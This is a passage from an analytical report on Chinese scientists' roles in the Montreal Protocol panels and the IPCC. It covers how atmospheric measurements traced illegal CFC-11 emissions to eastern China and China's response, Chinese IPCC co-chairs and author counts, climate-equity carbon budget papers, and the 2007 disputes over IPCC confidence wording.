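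When she stepped down, the parties endorsed another Chinese scientist, Shao Min, under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIV/20*. He served until November 2019, when new co-chairs from India and the United States took over under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXI/12*. Chinese scientists had by then helped to lead the panel for 26 consecutive years. Shao's term ended at the same Rome meeting where China reported on its illegal CFC-11 plants. There is no sign that the two were connected, and a British co-chair left at the same time.

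The effects panel studies what extra ultraviolet light does to people, crops and ecosystems. The other two panels deal with whether anyone is secretly making CFCs, and Chinese scientists have been less prominent on them. The parties replaced two co-chairs of the science panel in 2015, under *Decision XXVII/15*, and thanked two more departing co-chairs in a later decision on the Ozone Secretariat's website. The six scientists involved came from the United States, Britain, Togo and Rwanda. Hu Jianxin of Peking University had a role in the science panel's work, but not as a co-chair.

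Zhang Shiqiu, an environmental economist at Peking University, has served as a senior expert on the technology panel. The parties appoint senior experts for knowledge that the panel's co-chairs and the heads of its committees lack, according to ECOLEX's *Decision XXX/16* (2018). Committees for particular industries, such as foams and refrigeration, do much of the panel's detailed work. Each committee had co-chairs from both a developed and a developing country, according to *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* (Canan, Andersen and colleagues, 2015).

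Tang, Hu and Zhang all worked at the same university, a narrow base for a country with an industry as large as China's. Working there may have helped them get a hearing from officials in Beijing, but it gave them little contact with foam makers in Shandong.

### A gas that should have been disappearing

After 2010 no country was supposed to produce CFCs for ordinary uses. CFC-11 would keep escaping from old insulating foam for decades, but less of it each year, so its concentration in the air should have fallen faster and faster. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), by Stephen Montzka of the US agency NOAA, Dutton and colleagues, reported that the decline had slowed instead. The air samples came from sites far from any factory, where measurements reflect the whole hemisphere. The concentration fell by a steady 2.1 parts per trillion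 a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 a year from 2015 to 2017.

Getting from a concentration to an emission takes simple bookkeeping:

emissions = change in the amount in the air + amount destroyed

Montzka and colleagues assumed that a molecule of CFC-11 lasts 57.5 years on average, so about one part in 57.5 of the gas breaks down each year. One part per trillion of CFC-11 throughout the atmosphere weighs about 24,000 tonnes. In the mid-2000s the air held roughly 245 parts per trillion, or 5.9 million tonnes, of which about 102,000 tonnes broke down each year. The total was falling by only about 50,000 tonnes a year, so emissions must have been adding about 52,000. The same calculation for 2016, when the air held 230 parts per trillion and the decline was slower, gives about 72,000. The published estimates, from a model that also follows the gas between the hemispheres and into the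 stratosphere, are 54,000 ± 3,000 and 67,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year. Montzka and colleagues put the increase at 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year, or about 25 per cent.

This calculation could be wrong if winds carried less CFC-11 up to the stratosphere in those years, because less of it would break down and the slower decline would look like new emissions. Simulations with three-dimensional models of the atmosphere indicated that the winds could account for up to half of the apparent increase, but not all of it. Most CFC-11 comes from the northern hemisphere, and the gap in concentration between north and south had grown by 50 per cent, which no simulation with constant emissions reproduced.

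Measurements at the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii also suggested that the gas was coming from eastern Asia. In autumn, air from that region sometimes reaches the observatory carrying industrial gases such as HCFC-22, a refrigerant. After 2012, CFC-11 levels began to rise and fall with the levels of these gases, which they had not done before.

The main innocent explanation was the demolition of old buildings, which releases CFC-11 from insulation. But demolition should have raised emissions first in rich countries, which used most of the gas in the 1970s, and American emissions had fallen. Old products could account for the measurements only if the share of their gas that leaked each year had doubled in 15 years. The authors thought this improbable and concluded that somebody was making CFC-11 without reporting it.

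### From passing plumes to a regional estimate

Remote stations are good for measuring global totals, but they are poor for locating a source because the gas has mixed by the time it reaches them. Finding the source requires a station close enough to detect separate plumes. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used two such stations, at Gosan on the South Korean island of Jeju and on Hateruma, a small island in southern Japan. Both take frequent measurements and lie downwind of China for part of the year. Matthew Rigby, the lead author, told Science News in *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* that measurements from the Asian stations suggested rising emissions, while those from other regions were consistent with falling emissions.

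The method has three steps:

1. The researchers subtract the clean background concentration, which leaves the extra gas in each plume.
2. A weather model works out where the air had been in the preceding days, and how much a given release in each place would have raised the reading at the station.
3. They search for the set of emissions that best reproduces all the readings together.

Suppose there are only two source regions, A and B. On Monday the wind blows mainly from A, so every 1,000 tonnes a year released in A adds 0.5 parts per trillion at the station, and every 1,000 tonnes in B adds 0.1. On Tuesday the wind shifts, and the figures are 0.1 for A and 0.4 for B. The station records an extra 5.4 parts per trillion on Monday and 2.6 on Tuesday. The only emissions that fit both readings are 10,000 tonnes a year from A and 4,000 from B.

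The real problem has many small areas instead of two, thousands of readings, and errors in both the measurements and the winds. Many different maps of emissions would fit the readings about equally well. Researchers therefore start with an estimate of where the emissions are and adjust it to fit the data, so the answer depends partly on the starting estimate and the weather model. Four groups each ran their own version to see how much. All four found a large increase in eastern China, mostly in Shandong and Hebei provinces. Emissions there were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, give or take about 3,000. This increase was at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise.

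The estimate covers only the part of China from which the two stations can detect emissions, home to about a third of the population. It also can't trace the emissions to a particular factory or even a town. According to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*, the study could not determine which industries were responsible, so identifying them required direct inquiries.

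### What Beijing disputed and what it did

After the 2018 paper appeared, the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, contacted 25 Chinese companies that made foam or its ingredients. According to Caixin's *China Continues to Dispute Mounting CFC Pollution Evidence* (2019), 21 replied and 18 of those admitted using CFC-11. Staff at different factories said it was cheaper than the legal alternatives and worked better. Workers at one plant in Hebei hid the materials when they heard inspectors were coming. The EIA gave some company names to the Chinese government in June 2018, before publishing its findings.

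The first raids followed in July. In a letter to the *Guardian*, the Chinese embassy in London reported an investigation of 19 foam companies. According to EIA's *Illegal CFC-11 production*, the investigation had cleared 12, had found CFC-11 at one and had not finished checking the other six. Officials had also found two illegal producers. Between August and October they inspected 1,172 companies and, according to Caixin, found CFC-11 at ten. After laboratory tests they fined six companies a total of 1.4 million yuan (about $200,000).

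In March 2019 the government held a seminar in China on carrying out the Protocol and invited the researchers who wrote the *Nature* papers. But when Rigby and colleagues published in May, the environment ministry rejected their conclusion at a press briefing, saying that its inspections and domestic data did not substantiate the findings (Caixin, *China denies role in increased emissions of banned ozone depleting gas*, 2019). A ministry centre told China Daily that significant use of CFC-11 in the country was "impossible" (Hou, *'Impossible' that large amounts of ozone-harming CFC-11 used*, 2019).

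The inspections were weak evidence of how much CFC-11 was being made. From 2010 to the middle of 2018, officials nationwide dealt with 14 CFC-11 cases and destroyed 84 tonnes of the gas. Yet local inspectors in Shandong had established that a single company made 1,102 tonnes, 13 times as much, in less than a year across 2011 and 2012.

Chinese scientists raised better objections. Yao Bo, of the China Meteorological Administration, thought that there were too few monitoring stations and that the estimate could be off by nearly 50 per cent. He was right about the size of the uncertainty, which was published with the estimate, but the true figure could have been higher as well as lower. Even the low end of the range was an increase of about 4,000 tonnes a year in emissions of CFC-11, whose production was banned.

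Hu Jianxin, whom Caixin describes as a member of the Protocol's scientific assessment committee, asked where so much CFC-11 could have gone. Foam releases its gas slowly. If only a tenth of the CFC-11 used in foam escapes, 7,000 tonnes of emissions would mean about 70,000 tonnes of use. China's production quota for the main legal alternative was only a little over 60,000 tonnes, so the hidden market would have been larger than the legal one, which is hard to believe.

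The figure of one tenth is the weak part of this argument. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) gives industry estimates that 4 to 10 per cent of the gas escapes during manufacture and another 17 to 50 per cent during foam blowing. At those rates, emitting 7,000 tonnes would require producing about 13,000 to 35,000 tonnes. That would still be a very large illegal trade, but a possible one, and some of the gas may have left the country in ready-mixed foam ingredients, as the EIA suspected.

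The ministry kept disputing the figure but stepped up enforcement. Its account, circulated to the other parties as UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), describes three raids on hidden plants. Carbon tetrachloride, in the second column, is the main raw material for CFC-11.

| Raid | Carbon tetrachloride found | CFC-11 found | Suspects by October 2019 |
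|---|---|---|---|
| Dandong, Liaoning, July 2018 (behind a seafood workshop) | 145 tonnes | None listed | One had surrendered, one was at large; case at trial |
| Mengzhou, Henan, July 2018 (in an idle machine plant) | 32.6 tonnes | 29.9 tonnes | Five on bail awaiting trial |
| Bo'ai, Henan, May 2019 (in an idle resin workshop) | About 70 tonnes | 13 tonnes | Two under arrest, two at large |

The account lists no convictions. In the summer of 2019 officials inspected another 656 companies in 11 provinces and municipalities, tested products at 322 of them and sent samples from 37 for further analysis.

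Controlling carbon tetrachloride, a raw material for CFC-11, was probably the most useful step. CFC-11 plants are small, cheap and easy to hide, but their carbon tetrachloride came from only 16 companies, which produce it as a by-product of other chemicals and were all known to the government. From June 2019 the ministry stationed inspectors at all 16 in two-week shifts and required the companies to install meters that report their output continuously. It also paid for new testing laboratories and gave the provinces portable detectors. A group of chemical companies offered rewards of up to 500,000 yuan for information.

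China also planned its own network to measure ozone-depleting gases in the air, with construction starting in 2021 and measurements in 2022. This partly answered Yao's complaint that there were too few stations. The network would also give Chinese officials their own figures to compare with foreign ones, which could make later disputes easier to settle or prolong them.

### The decline, and when it began

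The remote stations soon recorded a faster decline in CFC-11. Montzka and colleagues combined data from NOAA and AGAGE, a separate international network, and found that by early 2020 the concentration was falling faster than in any year since regular measurements began in the 1970s. Global emissions dropped by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 ± 10,000 tonnes. At Mauna Loa, CFC-11 no longer rose and fell with the other industrial gases from Asia. These changes all occurred before the pandemic closed any factories.

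A regional study by Sunyoung Park, Luke Western and others appeared alongside it, as NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021) notes. They again used the stations at Gosan and Hateruma, with four sets of model calculations. They estimated that eastern China emitted 5,000 ± 1,000 tonnes in 2019, about 10,000 ± 3,000 tonnes below the annual level of 2014 to 2017 and slightly below that of 2008 to 2012. Montzka and colleagues calculate that eastern China accounted for 60 ± 30 per cent of the global decline, which they attribute mainly to enforcement in China and elsewhere.

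Park's team also tracked carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12, a related gas that the same factories may have released. Both were higher than expected after 2013, which is further evidence of illegal production, and both fell one to two years before CFC-11 did. The delay makes sense if production stopped first and fresh foam kept leaking CFC-11. This timing means that production probably started to fall in 2017 or 2018, possibly before Montzka's first paper came out in May 2018.

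Exposure may therefore not explain the whole decline. The anecdote from Hebei shows that foam makers were already afraid of Beijing's general environmental inspections. Officials in Shandong also knew about the problem. In 2017 Shao Changying, who was in charge of compliance at the province's environmental office, reported in a Chinese trade journal that many local companies had illegally bought or used CFC-11, and blamed low prices and the small risk of punishment. Some enforcement may have begun for domestic reasons, but the raids, the national inspections and the meters, which were aimed specifically at CFC-11, all came after the foreign findings, the first of them within weeks.

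### Panel membership or outside measurement

Little suggests that Chinese seats on the panels made the difference. A Chinese scientist co-chaired the effects panel throughout the years when CFC-11 emissions were rising. The post gave Shao Min no power to inspect factories, and his panel had no reason to look for them. Hu, who was closer to the question, publicly doubted the estimate. His doubts were reasonable for a scientist to raise, and they happened to suit the ministry. He or others may have given officials different advice in private, which would leave no public record.

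The panels helped identify and explain the problem, though none of this work depended on Chinese participation. Montzka's team noticed it partly by comparing measurements of the air with projections from the science panel's earlier assessments that assumed everyone obeyed the treaty. Lambert Kuijpers, a member of the team, had edited the synthesis report with Tang. After the discovery, the parties asked the technology panel to investigate, and its task force identified insulating foam as the most likely use.

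China's membership of the treaty mattered more than its membership of the panels. Because China was a party, making CFC-11 was a crime under Chinese law as well as a diplomatic embarrassment, and an office in Beijing was responsible for dealing with it. China also had to face the other parties at their meetings in 2018 and 2019, a pressure that resembles what Johnston called social influence. Beijing acted against the factories without conceding how much they had released. A government persuaded by the science would presumably have accepted the estimate, or at least stopped calling it impossible.

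China could not withhold the evidence of its CFC-11 emissions, because they blew across the sea to Korea and Japan, unlike threats where only the state holds the data. Outside measurement worked in this case partly by luck. Large parts of the world have no station downwind, and anyone could have made CFC-11 there without being traced. Montzka and colleagues wrote in 2021 that nobody had yet identified the regions behind the rest of the global increase.

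## Chinese scientists in the IPCC and their influence on policy in Beijing

Chinese scientists have been far more prominent in the IPCC than on the ozone panels. A Chinese scientist has co-chaired Working Group I, which covers the physical science of climate change, for every report since the third in 2001. All four who have held the post worked for the China Meteorological Administration (CMA), the national weather service, which also nominates China's authors. Because these scientists knew the evidence and worked inside the state, climate policy in Beijing is a good place to test whether taking part in an assessment can change what a government does.

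### Four co-chairs from the weather service

Zou Jingmeng, who had headed the China Meteorological Administration (CMA) and was then president of the World Meteorological Organization, campaigned for the IPCC's creation in 1988, according to *China's participation in and contribution to IPCC* (Gao, 2019). Gao managed China's IPCC work at the CMA and had served in the country's delegation to the UN climate talks, so hers is an official's account. She writes that the government takes part mainly to protect the interests of developing countries "from a scientific perspective" and to keep the assessments objective.

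| Co-chair | Report | Position in China |
|---|---|---|
| Ding Yihui | Third (2001) | First director of the CMA's National Climate Center, from 1994 |
| Qin Dahe | Fourth (AR4, 2007) and fifth (AR5, 2013) | Head of the CMA during AR4 |
| Zhai Panmao | Sixth (AR6, 2021) | Senior researcher at the CMA's research academy |
| Zhang Xiaoye | Seventh (AR7, in preparation) | Senior researcher at the same academy |

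Co-chairs have considerable power over the choice of authors and the drafting of the summary, but the Chinese co-chair always shares the post with a colleague from a developed country. Qin worked with the American Susan Solomon on AR4, and Zhang works with Robert Vautard of France.

Governments elect the co-chairs, so a candidate needs a state's backing as well as a scientific reputation. When the IPCC (2023) elected Zhang in Nairobi, delegates needed more than 45 rounds of voting to fill all the posts, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 25–28 July 2023* (2023). Under the rules on regional balance, each result could change who was eligible in the next round.

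Qin is the clearest case of one person working for both the Chinese government and the IPCC. Gao writes that every head of the CMA has served as China's focal point. Qin would therefore have been responsible for proposing Chinese authors while helping to lead a group that chose among the proposals. Colleagues abroad don't seem to have minded. The Canadian climate scientist John Stone told a parliamentary committee in Ottawa, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that Qin and Solomon were "impeccably well-qualified" and that their quality as scientists got the other authors to work together. As an IPCC insider, Stone could be expected to speak well of the co-chairs, but he volunteered that Qin ran the weather service and evidently saw no problem with it.

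The post has always been in Working Group I, so Chinese scientists have had the most authority over the part of the assessment that threatens Chinese interests least. Working Group I assesses how much the planet has warmed and why, and says little about which countries should cut their emissions. The Chinese delegation's best-known objections, in Brussels in 2007 and Berlin in 2014, were to the reports of the other two groups.

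### Who gets nominated, and how many

Chinese scientists who want to write for the IPCC normally go through the CMA. Like other focal points, it passes on only some of the names it receives (Tandon, *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*, 2025). Zhang Wenxia, an atmospheric scientist at Nanjing University, took this route. The government nominated her, and the IPCC Bureau selected her as a lead author of an AR7 chapter on large-scale changes in the climate (Nanjing University, *Prof. Wenxia Zhang selected as Lead Author for IPCC Seventh Assessment Report*, 2025).

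The CMA doesn't reserve the places for its own staff, who make up five of the 29 AR7 authors working in China. One of the more senior Chinese roles went to He Xiaojia of Renmin University, who will coordinate a Working Group II chapter on vulnerability, impacts and risks (Renmin University of China's *Professor He Xiaojia appointed CLA for IPCC Seventh Assessment Report* (2025)). But author lists include only the scientists who were selected, so they can't be used to tell whether the CMA held back a well-qualified scientist for political reasons.

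Published figures for Chinese participation range from 15 people to more than 2,400, but they don't conflict because they measure different things. The figure of 15 comes from a Zhejiang University press release carried in India Education Diary's *Zhejiang University*, and the others come from Gao.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 15 | Authors of the AR6 report of Working Group I, out of 234 |
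| 37 | Authors of all three AR6 working group reports |
| 60 | The same, plus authors of that cycle's special reports and technical papers |
| 148 | Everyone on a writing team from the first assessment to the sixth, including co-chairs and review editors |
| About 1,000 | Scientists whom the government has "mobilized" to take part in any way over the same period |
| More than 2,400 | Participants in 16 Chinese reviews of IPCC drafts during the AR5 cycle |

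The last figure exceeds the one above it, presumably because reviewers included officials from the 18 sectors that Gao mentions, or because she counted people once for each review they joined. The number of authors on the three main reports is the useful figure for comparing countries. China's count rose from three in the first assessment to 43 in AR5, then fell to 37 in AR6 and 29 in AR7.

The United States had 74 of the 721 AR6 authors that Carbon Brief counted in 2018, about 10 per cent, while China had about 5 per cent. (The total changes as authors join and drop out, and a fact sheet from the IPCC (2025) gives 743.) In AR7 the United States has 55 of 664 authors, or 8 per cent, and China has 4 per cent. The American share fell because the Trump administration kept its officials away from the Hangzhou session in February 2025 and disrupted the usual federal nominations. The apparent Chinese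 decline could partly reflect the change of source, as Tandon counts authors by where they work and Gao doesn't explain her method.

India's figure of 29 AR7 authors counts citizens, nine of whom work abroad, while China's 29 are counted by workplace. Counted by workplace, India would have about 20, plus any foreigners at Indian institutions. The same difference probably explains why the IPCC's announcement, reproduced in Woodwell Climate's *IPCC concludes selection of authors for its Seventh Assessment Report*, lists 111 countries and Tandon lists only 90.

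IPCC chair Jim Skea told Inside Climate News that scientists from countries such as China, India and Brazil were coming through in "much greater numbers" (*Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work*). Developing countries as a group do supply a record 42 per cent of AR7 authors, counted by where they work. But Skea's description doesn't seem to fit China, whose share of authors is now far below its share of the research those authors assess.

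### From the assessments to the ministries

In the 1990s, scientists had little say in China's climate diplomacy. According to *Shaping China's Climate Change Epistemic Community*, a working paper for the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science (Baark 2023), officials in a coordination group set up in 1990 largely defined the country's position. Meanwhile, Ding Yihui's National Climate Center received substantial funding and developed a network of 700 scientists. Ding argued that human influence on the climate had become more important than natural causes, a view that was only gradually gaining acceptance in China.

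Chinese scientists also began writing assessments of their own. From 1998 they copied the IPCC's procedures to produce *Evolving Climate and Environment in China*, and they later prepared a National Assessment Report on Climate Change, with editions that Gao dates to 2006, 2011 and 2015. Chen (2022), in *Experts and the science-policy interface in China's climate policy*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Amsterdam, dates the first to 2007. Drawing on these reports and on the government's submissions to the UN, Chen lists changes that a Chinese official would recognise as domestic problems:

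- Yields of wheat, maize and double-season rice had fallen, though those of single-season rice had risen.
- Less water was flowing past every measuring station on northern rivers such as the Yellow River.
- Sixteen provinces had suffered severe droughts in consecutive years.
- Higher seas and lower groundwater were letting salt water into supplies of fresh water near the coast.

A short global summary has no room for most of this detail. China's national reports drew the attention of ministries responsible for farming and water to climate change, and were easier to trust because their authors were Chinese. They may be the most useful result of the IPCC's work in China, although the IPCC had no part in writing them.

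In June 2005 Qin Dahe, the senior meteorologist Ye Duzheng and several other academicians wrote to the Central Committee of the Communist Party to propose a committee of experts that would advise the government on climate change. The government created the committee in early 2007. Ding Yihui was a vice-chairman, and most of the members were meteorologists and atmospheric physicists. That year China also published its national climate programme and formed a leading group of more than 20 ministers under the premier. According to Gao, as soon as an IPCC report comes out, every member of this group receives an explanation of its findings.

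So by 2007 Chinese IPCC scientists had access to the top of the government. Their role was partly to help it bargain. Experts led by Ding Yihui worked out what AR4 implied for China, and the results went to the negotiators preparing for the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference. Chen's thesis describes experts as supplying Chinese negotiators with "ammunition" that mixes science and politics. Any government would want to know how a report affects its position, so this is not peculiar to China. But it means that a well-attended briefing is poor evidence that ministers changed their minds about climate change.

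Baark's best example of influence on policy is more recent and has less to do with the IPCC. He Jiankun, an engineer at Tsinghua University, joined the expert committee in 2007 and became an adviser to the State Council in 2012. He Jiankun argued that the question was now how China should cut its emissions, rather than why. In 2019 Xie Zhenhua, who had been China's chief climate negotiator for most of the time since 2007, stepped down and became senior adviser to a large research group at Tsinghua that included He Jiankun. The group modelled ways to restructure the economy by 2050 and the costs and technology they would involve. In September 2020 Xi Jinping announced that China's emissions would peak before 2030 and that the country would become carbon neutral by 2060. Xie returned as climate envoy five months after the announcement.

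Baark concludes, plausibly, that this research supported Xi's decision. The models probably helped convince leaders that the goal was affordable. No outsider has seen the discussions, so it is harder to say whether the models gave Xi the idea or filled in the details of a goal he already had. Baark also counts Xie as a member of the expert community, which is circular in the same way as counting the American negotiator Richard Benedick among the ozone experts.

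### Ding Zhongli's carbon budget

Some Chinese scientists used the same skills to argue against the emission cuts that other experts were discussing. The best-known attempt came from Ding Zhongli, a geologist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences (not to be confused with Ding Yihui). In *2050年大气CO2浓度控制* (roughly, "Controlling atmospheric CO2 in 2050"), Ding Zhongli, Duan and colleagues (2009) calculated how much carbon each country had a right to emit. Their stated purpose was to provide numbers for the Copenhagen negotiations. The academy paid for the work, and one co-author worked in its General Office. The journal received the paper on 27 July 2009 and accepted it the next day.

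The calculation begins with the total that the world can emit:

1. In 2005 the air held 379.75 parts per million of carbon dioxide. A limit of 470 parts per million in 2050 leaves room for another 90.25.
2. Each part per million contains 2.12 billion tonnes of carbon, so the air can take 90.25 × 2.12 = 191.33 billion tonnes.
3. Oceans and land absorb about 54 per cent of what people emit, and 46 per cent stays in the air. People can therefore emit 191.33 ÷ 0.46 = 415.93 billion tonnes.
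4. Clearing forests and other changes in land use add about 1.5 billion tonnes a year, or 67.5 billion over 45 years. That leaves 348.43 billion tonnes for fossil fuels.
5. Dividing by the 6.515 billion people alive in 2005, and then by 45 years, gives each person 1.19 tonnes of carbon a year (4.36 tonnes of carbon dioxide).

A scheme that stopped here would give everyone the same allowance from 2006 onwards. Ding Zhongli and his colleagues also wanted to settle accounts for the past. For every year since 1900, they divided the world's emissions by its population and multiplied the result by each country's population, which gave the amount that the country would have emitted if everyone had emitted equally. They added these shares to the future allowance and subtracted what the country had really emitted. In billions of tonnes of carbon, three countries come out as follows:

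| | United States | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share, 1900–2005 | 15.6 | 65.4 | 46.4 |
| Equal share, 2006–2050 | 16.0 | 70.2 | 60.7 |
| Actual emissions, 1900–2005 | 85.9 | 25.7 | 7.8 |
| Left to emit, 2006–2050 | −54.3 | 109.9 | 99.3 |

By 1963, the United States had used up its entire emissions allowance for the period to 2050. From 1900 to 2005 it emitted 467.88 tonnes of carbon per person, compared with 24.14 in China. Since rich countries couldn't stop emitting, Ding Zhongli and his colleagues proposed that they should pay. At $20 per tonne of carbon dioxide, the G8 countries already owed $5.5 trillion, and would owe another $6.3 trillion by 2050 even if they made the cuts they were promising.

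In November 2009 the group submitted a second paper, which attacked seven proposals for cutting emissions. *国际温室气体减排方案评估及中国长期排放权讨论* (2009) appeared in the December issue, the same month as the Copenhagen conference. The English version is Ding, Duan and colleagues (2010), *On the major proposals for carbon emission reduction and some related issues*. One of the seven was a set of figures from AR4, which the group called the IPCC's proposal. Under this proposal, developed countries would cut their emissions by 25 to 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2020, and by 80 to 95 per cent by 2050, to keep carbon dioxide at about 450 parts per million.

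Ding Zhongli and his colleagues calculated how much developed countries' seemingly heavy cuts would leave for everyone else. Under a limit of 450 parts per million, the world could emit 255.11 billion tonnes from fossil fuels and cement between 2006 and 2050. Developed countries would still use 80 to 101 billion tonnes of this after the cuts. They would emit 2.3 to 3.3 times as much per person as developing countries, having emitted 7.54 times as much in the past. If they made the 40 per cent cut instead of the 25 per cent one, developing countries' allowance would rise only from 23.15 to 26.22 tonnes per person over the 45 years, and China would use up an average share in about 2021 instead of 2019.

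The group called this a "trap" because once negotiators set a global limit and a percentage cut for rich countries, they have also set what poor countries may emit, without anyone having to state or defend the number. Pointing this out was a real contribution, since percentage cuts conceal how unequal the starting points are, and a developing country's delegate could easily miss the implication.

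Brazil had already suggested in 1997 that countries' responsibilities should depend on their cumulative emissions. In India, the Centre for Science and Environment's *Burden Sharing* made an objection similar to the Chinese one, that negotiators first decided what industrialised countries could manage and then compelled the rest of the world to fit in. Yu et al. (2015) list several other Chinese groups that argued for cumulative rights per person in 2009, including one at the State Council's research centre.

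Even so, several choices in the papers suited China, and physics required none of them. For example, the 2009 paper held every country's population at its 2005 level when sharing out the future allowance, which gave China 20 per cent. The UN forecasts it cites elsewhere had the world's population growing from 6.5 to 9.1 billion by 2050 and China's only from 1.31 to 1.41 billion, or 15 per cent of the total. Using those forecasts would have moved part of China's allowance to faster-growing countries in Africa and South Asia.

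The limit of 470 parts per million was convenient too. Ding Zhongli and his colleagues arrived at it by assuming that carbon dioxide would keep rising at 2 parts per million a year, about the current rate. They defended it by arguing that greenhouse gases equivalent to 150 parts per million of carbon dioxide had warmed the planet by about 0.6°C since 1880, so another 80 or so should warm it by less than 0.1°C per decade. This estimate ignores the cooling effect of pollution particles, although their second paper mentions the IPCC's finding that the particles roughly cancel the warming from gases other than carbon dioxide. In that case, an increase of only about 89 parts per million caused the 0.6°C, and the same method gives about 0.12°C per decade. That would still be too low, because oceans delay much of the warming. The planet has since warmed about twice as fast as the original estimate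 allowed.

The second paper's calculations also do not fully support its main conclusion. It calculates that China could claim about 90 billion tonnes under a limit of 450 parts per million, and 110 billion under 470, including credit for past emissions. It then concludes that China can "logically and morally" argue for 110 to 130 billion under either limit. That range is close to what the group expected China to emit anyway. Under the stricter limit, it would give China, which has a fifth of the world's people, 43 to 51 per cent of the world's remaining emissions.

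The work was skilled, and much of it was correct. The first five steps use ordinary carbon accounting that a scientist in any country could check. Sharing emissions equally among people and counting from 1900 are moral choices, and there is a reasonable case for them. Ding Zhongli and his colleagues conceded that rich countries had an argument for a later starting date, since poor countries had benefited from technology that rich countries invented. The problem is that the papers present the moral choices and the physics as a single result, in a form that a delegation could use in negotiations.

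The papers also show that China's place in the IPCC had created little trust in the panel. AR4 had a Chinese co-chair for the physical science, but the second paper calls it "natural to speculate" that scholars from developed countries had designed the IPCC's "extremely unfair" figures. The IPCC does not propose targets, but in 2009 most of the studies it drew on came from rich countries. Bolin had argued for including developing countries because of this kind of suspicion. The co-chair's presence did nothing to relieve it on the question of who should cut emissions and by how much.

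### Which came first, the science or the policy

*China's Participation in Global Governance on Climate Mitigation* argues that Chinese experts helped to move the country from symbolic participation in climate talks to substantial cooperation. In another Max Planck paper, *China's Climate Change Research Contributions from a Global Perspective*, Budian and Baark (2025) found something closer to policy coming first and research flourishing afterwards, whereas the first paper's argument might lead us to expect the opposite order.

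A database search for English-language articles from 2000 to 2023 with "climate change" in the title, abstract or keywords returned 297,682 results, of which 45,488 had authors at Chinese institutions. Few of these date from before 2010. The National Natural Science Foundation of China, which supported more than half of the Chinese articles, funded only one or two projects a year on climate policy before 2009. It funded 30 in 2011, after the government made energy and climate change a funding priority in its five-year plan for 2011 to 2015. China produced nearly 30 per cent of the world's climate change articles in 2022 and 2023, and published more than the United States in 2023.

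China's leaders took up climate change first, then research funding increased, and then scientists published more papers. Some of the increase would have happened anyway, because Chinese scientists were publishing more on almost every subject. A search for English articles also misses work in Chinese. But the jump in funded projects directly after the plan is hard to explain except as a result of it. China's large and respected research community was mainly a result of its climate policy and can't have been the original cause of that policy. Chinese publications made up only 2.8 per cent of the citations on physical science in AR5 and 1.6 per cent of those on mitigation, although China supplied 43 of the report's authors.

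The case for influence is stronger for the small group of senior scientists who were active earlier. Ding Yihui was warning about human influence on the climate well before the funding arrived. Qin and Ye wrote their letter in 2005, when cutting emissions looked expensive and China's energy use was growing faster than its economy. They already held senior posts, so they had little need of a new field to make their careers. The government had not yet made the decision they asked for, and it then did what they proposed, which is better evidence of influence than any number of IPCC authors.

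The letter led to a committee, but it is much less clear that scientists were responsible for the content of the 2007 programme. Its main target was to cut energy use per unit of GDP by about 20 per cent between 2005 and 2010, and the government had already adopted that target in its 2006 five-year plan, before AR4 came out. Officials had other reasons to want it, including the cost of fuel and the strain on power supplies. China was also overtaking the United States as the largest emitter, which made it harder to leave climate policy to others.

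The most likely sequence is therefore that a few well-placed scientists, backed by the IPCC's authority, first helped persuade leaders that climate change was a serious problem that needed expert advice. Those leaders, who also had their own reasons to save energy, then funded a much larger research community, which gave them both the equity arguments of 2009 and the models behind the 2060 goal. Some researchers contributed to both. The acknowledgements in the second of Ding Zhongli's papers credit a "He J. K.", presumably He Jiankun, with providing data.

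Foreign scientists play a smaller part in Chinese climate research than they once did. Budian and Baark found that around half of the collaboration on Chinese climate papers was international until about 2015. Co-authors within China now outnumber foreign ones several times over, partly because the country has many more trained scientists. The share of Chinese climate papers with American co-authors fell from about 25 per cent in 2017 to 13 per cent in 2023, as the US government grew suspicious of scientific ties with China. IPCC author teams are one of the places where Chinese and American climate scientists still have to agree on what counts as good evidence, but both countries now have fewer people on these teams.

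## Disputes over IPCC wording in Brussels in 2007 and Berlin in 2014

In early 2007 the Chinese delegation challenged the IPCC's statements of certainty twice in a little over two months. The first challenge came in Paris, over the AR4 summary on physical science, whose drafting Qin Dahe had helped to oversee. The draft stated that greenhouse gases had "very likely" caused most of the observed warming. *The Politics of Approval* records that China and Saudi Arabia proposed removing "very" or qualifying the phrase, but the approved summary kept it. In April, when governments met in Brussels to approve the summary on climate impacts, the same two delegations objected to another "very", and the whole statement of confidence was removed.

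In Berlin in 2014, governments deleted charts that grouped countries' emissions by income. The dispute was more about which countries the charts would seem to blame than about the evidence. China's role is harder to establish than in the Brussels dispute.

### One word in Brussels

The disputed sentence was the headline of the section on impacts that scientists had already observed. In the authors' draft, regional climate changes, particularly rising temperatures, were affecting many natural systems, and the authors had "very high confidence" in this. AR4 gave each level of confidence a numerical meaning:

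| Confidence | Chance that the finding is correct |
|---|---|
| Very high | At least 9 in 10 |
| High | About 8 in 10 |
| Medium | About 5 in 10 |
| Low | About 2 in 10 |
| Very low | Less than 1 in 10 |

China and Saudi Arabia asked for "high confidence", which would have at least doubled the stated chance of error. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 April 2007* (2007), France, Austria, Belgium, Britain, the United States, Germany and Canada all wanted to keep the authors' assessment. Britain suggested "very likely" as an alternative, but China opposed this too. That term comes from the IPCC's separate likelihood scale, which describes how probable an outcome is rather than how much the authors trust a finding.

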